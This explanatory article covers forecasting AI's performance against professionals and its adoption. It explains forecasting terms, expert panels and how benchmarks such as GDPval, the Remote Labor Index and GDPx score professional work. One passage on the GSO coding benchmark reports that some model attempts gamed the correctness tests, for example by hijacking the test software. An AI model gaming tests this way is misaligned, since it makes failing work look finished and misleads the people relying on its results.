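# Forecasting how often AI will match professionals, and how fast it will be adopted

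## What is forecast, who forecasts it and the terms used

Forecasting AI progress means assigning probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and how widely people will use them. A typical question is what share of professional tasks the best AI system will win or tie against an experienced practitioner a year from now. A judge decides whether the system wins or ties by comparing its work with the practitioner's work on the same brief. Forecasters answer with a number and usually a range, and their forecasts are scored for accuracy a year later.

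How often AI matches professionals is a separate quantity from what happens to jobs or how much office work a machine could take over, though people often read it as a statement about one of these. The three can differ widely for the same system in the same month.

### Win rate, automation rate and adoption

Suppose a marketing manager needs a one-page announcement for a shop opening. She gives the brief to a copywriter with ten years' experience and to an AI system, removes the names from the two pages and asks a colleague which is better. The colleague is the grader, a term that covers any person, panel or model that judges the work, together with the rule it applies. She repeats this with 100 briefs, and the colleague prefers the AI's page 38 times, prefers the copywriter's 50 times and can't choose 12 times (the numbers are invented, as in all the examples in this section). The AI's win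 rate is 38%, while its wins plus ties come to 50%. The claim that AI matches professionals half the time holds only if ties are counted, so anyone who quotes such a share has to state how it treats ties.

The automation rate is the share of whole projects in which a client would accept the AI's deliverable in place of the professional's. Suppose a couple hires a designer to redo their kitchen and expects a floor plan, a measured drawing for the joiner, a priced list of materials and a picture of the result. If an AI system produces a good picture but a drawing with the sink across the doorway, the project counts as a failure because the couple still needs the designer.

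This all-or-nothing standard can make the automation rate much lower than the scores on separate tasks. If a system handles each of five parts acceptably 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes the whole project 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. With ten parts, it does so 11% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the harder projects, so the system would complete more projects than this calculation suggests, but the automation rate would still be lower than the task scores.

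Adoption is measured use of AI by workers or firms. A bookkeeper who pastes receipts into a chat assistant and then checks the totals herself adds to adoption. The assistant could lose every blind comparison against her and still save her an hour. Conversely, a law firm may forbid a tool that wins most of its comparisons if the firm's insurer objects.

Forecasts of adoption also use different units. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ask forecasters what share of US work hours generative AI assists. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a web page of running forecasts about the US workforce, tracks the share of workers who use AI daily. Suppose ten people in an office each work 40 hours over a five-day week, and five of them use an AI assistant for an hour every workday. Then 50% of the workers use AI daily, but AI assists only 25 of their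 400 total work hours, or about 6%. Comparing a forecast in one unit with a measurement in the other can therefore make an accurate forecast look badly wrong.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

Another invented example illustrates most of the remaining terms. The best AI system's combined share of wins and ties on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) rose from 20% to 50% over the past year. A forecaster must estimate the probability that this share will reach 75% within the next year.

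She begins with comparable cases. Suppose she finds 20 earlier benchmarks on which the best score had reached about half of the maximum, and on 8 of them the score rose another 25 points within a year. Those 20 benchmarks are her reference class, and 8 in 20, or 40%, is the base rate. If she has no other evidence, 40% is also her prior, the probability she holds before she sees a given new result. Much of the judgement is in choosing the reference class. A colleague who includes only benchmarks with human graders might get a base rate of 3 in 10, and arithmetic can't settle which of the two classes is more like the present case.

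Four months later a developer publishes a model that scores 62%. The forecaster checks which of her 20 benchmarks had an early jump of that size. Of the 8 that went on to gain 25 points, 6 had one, as did 3 of the 12 that didn't. This means 6 of the 9 benchmarks with an early jump gained 25 points, so her revised probability, the posterior, is 6/9, or 67%.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above, and it has no upper or lower limit. Forecasters like this scale partly because they can revise a forecast by adding a number to its log-odds. The early jump occurred in 75% of the successes and 25% of the failures, so seeing it adds ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 to the log-odds, whatever the prior was. Her log-odds therefore rise from −0.41 to +0.69.

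The same scale helps with projecting a share forward. Her benchmark went from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line continues to 80% and then to 110%, which is impossible. In log-odds the two observed values are −1.39 and 0. Equal steps lead to +1.39 and +2.77, which convert back to 80% and 94%. (That the trend passes 75% within the year while the base rate gives only a 40% chance of getting there is no slip in the example. Trends and base rates often disagree, and a forecaster has to decide how much weight each deserves.)

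A probability for a single threshold leaves out much of what she believes. A fuller forecast gives a median and an interval for the share itself. She thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance below its lower end and a 10% chance above its upper end. Before the new result, she might have given a median of 72% and an 80% interval from 58% to 86%. If the spread is bell-shaped, this agrees with her 40% chance of reaching 75%. Afterwards, she might give a median of 79% and an 80% interval from 67% to 91%.

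Readers should check which interval they are looking at. Some surveys collect the 25th and 75th percentiles, which bound a 50% interval. Her original belief would run from about 65% to 79% as a 50% interval, and a reader who mistook this for an 80% interval would think she was nearly twice as confident as she was.

When the year is over, the Brier score measures how far off a probability was. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some scorers sum over both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

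| Illustration: will the share reach 75%? | Before the 62% result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 67% |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | +0.69 |
| Brier score if it does | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The bottom row shows that if the share falls short, her revision makes her score worse, even though it was the right response to what she knew. One settled question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so people who compare forecasters average their scores over many questions.

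The squared formula also gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 40%, her expected score is 0.24 if she reports 40%, 0.28 if she reports 60% and 0.40 if she reports zero. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Forecasts in percentiles need a different formula, but proper rules exist for them too.

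### Who makes the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. In their account of its first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Most of them earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. That tournament's questions concerned geopolitics, so the label alone does not prove skill at forecasting AI. LEAP also surveys 1,400 members of the American public, largely people who had put unusual effort into earlier FRI studies. FRI weights their answers to match the US population.

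About once a month, FRI sends the panel five or six questions. Each comes with background, any past values, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for settling the question. Some questions are about capabilities, such as benchmark scores, and others are about adoption, which FRI lists under a separate heading. Panelists give a probability, a single estimate or, for most quantities, their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and write down their reasons. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy as measured by proper scoring rules.

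The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The expert therefore spent about eight minutes per question, which is short for an economist unfamiliar with the benchmark. The actual time is probably longer, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page to look something up.

When FRI writes in its summaries that "the median expert gives a 25% chance" that a value will be at or below some level, it means that FRI took every expert's 25th percentile for that value and reported the median. When FRI reports several percentiles this way, there may not be any single expert whose forecasts match all of them.

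Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those FRI invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the aggregate results barely changed. People who agree to monthly surveys about AI may still differ from their colleagues in ways the reweighting didn't cover.

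The panel's main advantage over a one-off poll is that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can ask the same people a question again. It first did so between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds, so differences between the rounds can't come from a change in who answered.

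AI Digest runs a yearly survey open to anyone. According to a participant writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Sage is the organisation behind it, and the 2025 edition had eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one on AI companies' revenue and one on public concern about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. The respondents are enthusiasts and, on the whole, expect fast progress.

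OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the 2025 survey was still open. The leaderboard lists 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's aggregate is the median of all respondents' median forecasts, so it combines forecasts from people who had seen o3's scores and people who hadn't.

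The AI Futures Project is a research group whose staff include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve rapidly. The group helped AI Digest build the 2026 survey, and several of its staff enter their own forecasts. Lifland kept his entry anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of settling the 2025 questions and choosing the scoring method.

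Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can register, enter a probability or a full distribution, and change it at any time. Its main forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters compete for rankings, medals and some cash prizes; they don't stake money, so Metaculus isn't a market. For its questions on the US workforce, Metaculus also engaged five "Pro Forecasters". It picks them from top scorers who have forecast on at least 75 settled questions, and requires them to explain their reasoning. Metaculus describes the Community Prediction as well calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. It concedes that the workforce questions cover a longer horizon than its usual ones, so that record is a weaker guide to their accuracy.

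Some forecasters are now AI systems. On 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system had won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, with other AI systems second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best humans on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they do on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?). AI systems did markedly worse on these when FRI tested them about a year before that essay, which describes a newer measurement as still in preparation. This matters for adoption because many of the useful questions about it are conditional, such as how many firms would use a system if it matched their staff.

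### The order of work

To answer the opening question, a forecaster first has to learn how graders score professional work, because a different grader can change how often the AI is judged to match professionals even when the AI is the same. The question should then be worded so that two people who disagree about AI will still agree on the answer once the date arrives. Next, the forecaster takes a prior from base rates, calculates how far each new benchmark result should move it, and can compare that with how far experienced forecasters moved on similar news. It makes sense to apply the estimate to adoption only after these steps, and adoption needs its own base rates. Past forecasts come last, because whether a forecast was right means little until one knows what the forecaster was trying to predict.

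## How graders turn professional work into a score

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a large version of the test in which a colleague compared a copywriter's page with an AI system's. Its best-known number is how often a model's work wins or ties against a professional's. Other groups have built tests of professional work on which the best systems score far lower.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

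*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the team chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each job do, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if tasks labelled digital made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

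OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists 44 occupations, five in each of nine sectors except retail, which has four. They include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives, and the people in them together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval tests only the part of a nurse's job that produces a file, such as a care plan. OpenAI also left out tasks that depend on conversation, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

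OpenAI hired professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation (14 on average) to write the tasks, and accepted about one applicant in ten. For each task, the writer turned a piece of real work into a request, attached the files a colleague would need and supplied a finished deliverable. Other experts then reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii turns a list of booking steps and a set of screenshots into a branded PDF manual for the team. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

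The requests are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length in a side experiment, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse.

Human experts grade a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI has made public. Each grader works in the same occupation as the task writer. The grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each verdict is a win, a tie or a loss for the AI. For the 2025 results, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's score is based on 1,980 verdicts.

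The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a machine. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name.

Some tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that about 5% of the tasks are set on a date that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

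### Wins, ties and parity

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first in the original results, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. For OpenAI's models, Patwardhan and colleagues also list win rates without ties of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprint from TechCrunch, gives GPT-4o 13.7% with ties included. Either graders almost never called a tie with GPT-4o, or the two figures come from different counts.

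By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74%. Brand and Burnham give the split for the two leading models, and the last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins plus ties | Ties counted as half | Wins among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 67% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 50% | 21% | 71% | 60.5% | 63% |

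The two models are 3 points apart when ties are counted with wins and 10 points apart when only wins are counted. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) calls GPT-5.2's 70.9% a win rate, but that figure includes ties, and graders preferred the model's work only half the time. Epoch AI's default chart shows only wins, while Brand and Burnham, also writing for Epoch AI, prefer wins plus ties. They argue that some tasks leave little room to improve on a competent professional's answer, so nobody knows how high the win rate could go.

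Counting ties in full has a drawback too, because two equal competitors can both score above 50%. If two equally good accountants compete on 100 tasks and the grader can't choose on 20 of them, each wins 40 and scores 60% on wins plus ties. A system that passes 50% on this measure may therefore still be somewhat worse than the professionals, even though Patwardhan and colleagues call 50% the parity line on a later conference poster. If ties count as half, parity is at 50% however many ties there are, and both GPT-5.2 models pass it on that measure too.

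The 74% is probably out of date. Clauday's *GPT-5.5 kills the benchmark* puts GPT-5.5 almost 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on GDPval, so OpenAI or others have scored newer models, though it is a weak source and gives no totals. The February figures remain useful because they separate wins from ties.

### What graders' disagreement does to the score

Human graders of GDPval agree with each other 71% of the time, but the figure needs some unpacking. Patwardhan and colleagues convert each verdict to a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if she prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same deliverable, agreement is

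1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

averaged over all such pairs. Identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win counts as half. The average was 70.8%. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could distort a win rate. Assume that there are no ties, that one deliverable in every pair really is better, and that both graders err with the same probability *e*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

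(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.71

and *e* comes to 0.176, or about 18%. Now suppose the AI's work is truly better in 90% of comparisons. Graders credit it with 82.4% of those, and by mistake with 17.6% of the rest:

0.9 × 0.824 + 0.1 × 0.176 ≈ 0.76

Under these assumptions, a system with a true win rate of 90% would score 76%, and one whose work was always better would score 82%. Averaging more verdicts from the same kind of grader makes the score steadier but doesn't reduce this bias towards 50%. A majority vote of three graders would reduce it, because the panel would err only about 8% of the time. The system with a true win rate of 90% would then score 83%.

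GPT-4o's result shows that the assumptions don't hold up well. If graders erred 18% of the time on every pair, a system whose work was always worse would still win 18% of its comparisons, but GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Graders evidently make fewer errors when one deliverable is plainly worse. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, so agreement is probably below 71% for the strongest ones, which would make the distortion larger than in the example.

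Graders' errors are also unlikely to be independent. If an attractive layout misleads both graders, they agree but are both wrong, which inflates the agreement figure. The 71% figure also doesn't distinguish cases where graders pick opposite winners from cases where only one calls a tie.

The least safe assumption may be that one deliverable is always better. One sales manager might want a two-page summary while another wants the full table. If they disagree for that reason, neither is mistaken, and a score of 76% needs no correction because it is the share of professionals who would choose the AI's version.

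Patwardhan and colleagues also asked a new set of experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. The experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in 23% of their ratings and called it bad or catastrophic in about 29% (catastrophic in 3%). In the rest, nearly half, they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so work that loses on GDPval is often still usable.

### Whether polish sways graders

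GDPval scores vary widely with the type of file. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suspects that graders reward tidy formatting and good visuals even when the content is no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. PDFs, Excel files and a mixed category of other formats make up over 80% of the deliverables, so such a bias would raise the overall score.

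Other results fit that suspicion. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its pages to images, inspect them and fix any problems. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

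Those 5 points are only a rough estimate of how much formatting affects the score. The same instructions also required GPT-5 to check its work against the request, which may account for part of the gain, and most of its presentations still had serious faults afterwards.

There are decent replies to The Decoder's argument. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different work, so the 14% and 48% figures aren't directly comparable. Formatting is also part of the job, since a manager can't present a slide with text running off the edge. The graders also spent over an hour on each comparison. When they preferred the professional's work, the reason they gave most often was that the AI had failed to follow the instructions, although people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones.

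Brand and Burnham remain unsure because OpenAI hasn't described how it gets graders to judge as a paying customer would. Giving graders the same content twice, once well designed and once as plain text, could settle much of this. For now, it seems likely that polish adds some points to GDPval scores and that differences between tasks explain much of the gap between file types.

### Whole projects that a client would accept

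Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had very different scores on three tests of professional work. It scored 53% on the finance questions in Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench), where an answer can earn partial credit. It scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which consists of complete freelance projects.

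The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) with Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in the benchmark, across 23 kinds of freelance work such as architecture, video animation and game development. Freelancers had already done all of them for paying clients on Upwork, taking 29 hours and charging about $600 per project on average. The AI gets the client's brief and the input files. Evaluators then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where they decide it is.

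This measure is worded much like GDPval's wins plus ties, so the choice of measure can't explain why the top scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval and 4% on this test. The projects here are longer and mostly visual, and one bad component can ruin the whole deliverable. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and pictures of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows it beside two other Fable 5 deliverables and concludes that a client would accept none of the three.

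Fable 5 nevertheless holds the highest published automation rate, 15.8% in July 2026, or 38 of the 240 projects. The best system at the launch scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, slightly above the figure the Center now publishes.) Because there are so few projects, the 15.8% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, assuming they are a random sample of such work.

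Part of the rise comes from a better test setup. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a budget of $150 per project, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. The better setup doesn't explain the whole rise. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 also had the extra software and a much longer time limit but scored only about 4%.

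You also can't predict the results from how long the work takes a person. On GDPval, win rates are highest for tasks under two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer, but on the RLI, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the freelancer's hours. AI systems fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

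### Tests with no credit for partial success

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published AA-Briefcase in June 2026. Its 91 tasks imitate office projects that last several weeks, and the AI has to find the facts in thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Graders use a rubric, and a task counts as fully solved only if the work meets every criterion. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 did best, solving 3% of the tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Weaker models tended to miss relevant files or hand in unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerge from combining several sources.

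When a task counts as complete only if every criterion is met, a system can score 3% even though it meets most of the criteria. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a system passes each one 84% of the time, independently of the others. It completes 0.84²⁰ ≈ 3% of the tasks. If its failure rate on each criterion halves, from 16% to 8%, it completes 19%. If that halves again, to 4%, it completes 44%. A system that improves steadily on the criteria can therefore score near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, and a forecast that extends a straight line through the early scores would miss the climb.

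These figures are illustrative, and failures probably cluster here too. Suppose instead that the system passes 98% of the criteria on the easy half of the tasks and 70% on the hard half. The average is still 84%, but the system now completes about 33% of all tasks, nearly all of them easy. A forecaster can't work out the share of completed tasks from the average pass rate alone.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026 and intends it to replace GDPval. According to Under30CEO, the firm objects that OpenAI puts every needed detail in GDPval's requests and that human graders agree only 71% of the time. GDPx places the AI in a simulated workplace and gives it up to eight hours per task. In one finance task, the AI joins a mock private-equity deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and it has to find the facts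 it needs among some 2,000 files.

The tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, biology, software and law. Each model makes three attempts, and its score is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, with every field weighted equally. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report from Tamindir, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Without those two fields, Opus 5.5 would average about 15%.

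GDPx scores also depend on what developers permit their models to do. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If SemiAnalysis leaves out the three fields where the filters were triggered (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), GPT-6 Astra ranks first. A firm using the model for such work would face the same filters, so the lower score is right for some purposes. But it's a poor measure of what the model can do, and it could rise suddenly if a developer loosened a filter.

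### AI models as judges

An expert needs over an hour per comparison, so test builders would like a model to do the grading. PRBench shows model grading at its most favourable. Professionals wrote a rubric for each of its 1,100 finance and law questions, with 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and OpenAI's o4-mini checks each answer against them. For example, a rubric for a tax question might give 10 points for the correct rate, 6 for the deadline and 4 for explaining the risk, and subtract 8 for recommending an unlawful deduction. An answer with only the right rate and deadline would get 16 of 20 points, or 80%. If it also recommended the unlawful deduction, it would get 8 points, or 40%.

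On PRBench, the o4-mini judge agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). That is well above the 71% for GDPval, but each PRBench judgment is much narrower. It's easier to agree on whether an answer names the deadline than on which of two slide decks is better. The rubric's author has already made the difficult choices, and if the rubric omits something a client would care about, the score won't reflect it.

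Claude Opus 4.6's 53% on the finance questions is therefore a share of points. It doesn't measure how often the model matches professionals, because the judge compares its answers with a rubric and not with a professional's answer, which might itself earn less than full marks. The best score on the harder half of the finance questions was 39%, from GPT-5 Pro.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval receives the request, the files, a rubric and both deliverables, and picks the better deliverable. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than they agree with each other. Random picks would agree 50% of the time, so the grader is 16 points above chance and the experts are 21 points above. The grader runs on GPT-5 and agrees with experts less often when grading work from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI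 offers the grader to other researchers but doesn't use it in place of experts.

The Center for AI Safety had a worse experience with a judge for the RLI. It built an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's, then adjusted the agent's threshold until it matched the human pass rate on four earlier systems, 3.3%. On two newer models the judge was far too generous:

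| Automation rate | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the systems nearly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge overrated the newer models. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which AI agents don't do reliably. So the worry about polish applies to AI judges at least as much as to people.

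Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, a variant that uses only the public tasks. In the version Brand and Burnham describe, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the outputs of two AI models, and the results of many such contests produce an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 76% for 200. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 on top with 1890.

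No professional's work enters these contests, so Opus 4.8's rating of 1890 doesn't measure how often it matches a professional. If every model became worse by the same amount, the ratings wouldn't change. To compare models with people, Artificial Analysis would have to enter professionals' deliverables in the contests. If those deliverables earned a rating of 1600 (an invented figure), Opus 4.8 would be expected to beat them about 84% of the time.

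GDPval-AA can still suggest how models would rank under human grading. Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might exceed 74% if OpenAI graded it officially, because it did substantially better than GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA. This inference works only if Gemini 3 Pro's grades favor the same qualities as the human experts' grades.

### Who builds the tests

OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval ranks, and it chose the occupations and hired the graders. A competitor's model came first in the initial results, which makes crude favouritism unlikely. None of the paper's authors served as a grader, and the graders' pay didn't depend on which model did well. But owning the test gives OpenAI other advantages. It trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and that version's score went up. It also holds 1,100 similar unpublished tasks, which its rivals can't practise on.

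Companies that sell training data have the opposite interest. When a test exposes a weakness, they can offer AI developers the data to fix it. Fourteen such start-ups wrote the tasks for GDPx, according to Tamindir, so the zeros in law and finance are also good advertising for them. SemiAnalysis responds that it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. Scale AI, which also sells training data, produced PRBench and runs the human grading for the RLI. Mercor, another training-data company, made APEX-Agents and had its tasks revised to make them harder for AI models. Brand and Burnham can't tell how far the revisions moved the tasks from ordinary work.

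Artificial Analysis also has business ties to a developer. In July 2026 it announced a benchmark launched in partnership with Google DeepMind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At least earlier that year, a Google model was the judge on GDPval-AA, though the top-rated model there in June came from Anthropic.

A non-profit may also have a stake in the result. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* explains that the Center uses the RLI in its public campaign about job losses. A fast-rising automation rate helps that campaign. But when the Center's automated judge scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at about 18%, the Center published the human graders' figures of 6% and 8% as the correct ones and explained why the judge was wrong.

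Outsiders can check only the tasks that the builders publish. OpenAI has released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, and the RLI's builders have released 10 of their 240. Brand and Burnham read public samples and found them generally reasonable. They were less sure about what might be missing, partly because the RLI's builders paid freelancers an average of only $41 for an old project, and the two reviewers didn't know what OpenAI had paid its task writers. The later version of the GDPval paper gives a minimum of $40 an hour. Releasing more tasks would make such checks easier, but developers could then train their models on them.

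## Writing a question that can be settled

Two forecasters could see the same GDPval results for GPT-5.2 and disagree about whether it passed 70%, because its score of 71% includes ties. Resolution criteria are meant to prevent such disputes, and for a benchmark question they have to cover at least the nine points in the table below. The right-hand column comes from an AI Digest 2026 survey question about GSO, a test of whether AI can make software run faster.

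| Point to fix | Rule in the GSO question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | The official task set, or the newest version if GSO updates it with comparable scope |
| Metric | The share of tasks solved on GSO's leaderboard, after a penalty for cheating |
| Ties | A speedup of at least 95% of the human expert's counts as solved, so a near tie is a success |
| Systems and tools | Any realistic system, with any tools that give it no unfair advantage over people |
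| Attempts | One per task |
| Cost limit | No more than the human wages for the same result |
| Who may report | GSO's leaderboard, with Eli Lifland as final judge |
| Closing date | 31 December 2026, though Lifland may accept a later test of a model released in 2026 |
| Changes and withdrawal | Lifland adjusts or disqualifies scores inflated by training on the tasks; no rule for withdrawal |

The full rule appears in Manifold's *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a play-money prediction market on the same question. Traders choose between ranges of scores, and the rule specifies which range includes each boundary score. For example, a score of exactly 40% belongs to the 40–50% range.

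### Cheating and cost in the GSO question

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from ten software projects. The AI gets the code and a performance test, and has to speed up the program without breaking it. In a later post, Shetty and Jain (2025) reported that up to 30% of a model's attempts passed the correctness tests by gaming them. GSO now runs a detector that compares each attempt with the expert's solution and penalises tricks such as hijacking the test software. With the penalty, OpenAI's o3 fell from second to sixth place. A question about "the best GSO score" would leave open whether the score with or without the penalty counts.

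The cost limit is the most complicated clause. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks that would cost $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 in human wages, and an AI system solves three of them. The judge adds up the three lowest costs, which gives $600, then adds $300, the highest of those three, for each of the two unsolved tasks. The system may spend up to $1,200 in total, about what an employer would pay if she stopped work on any task at $300. The limit would be the same if the system solved the $1,000 task and missed the $100 one, which slightly disadvantages systems that solve expensive tasks.

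The rule doesn't specify hardware, which matters for a test of speed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* reran the human experts' own solutions on four types of Google Cloud machine, and only 39 of GSO's 102 solutions met the benchmark's validity rules every time. No rule can list every condition in advance, but taking the score from one official leaderboard reduces the problem, because forecasters at least know whose setup will count for the conditions left out.

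### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. The harness is the software that shows the model each screen and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The answer to "Will any system pass 90%?" would have been no with the standard harness and yes with the other.

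The standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its best score with the standard harness.

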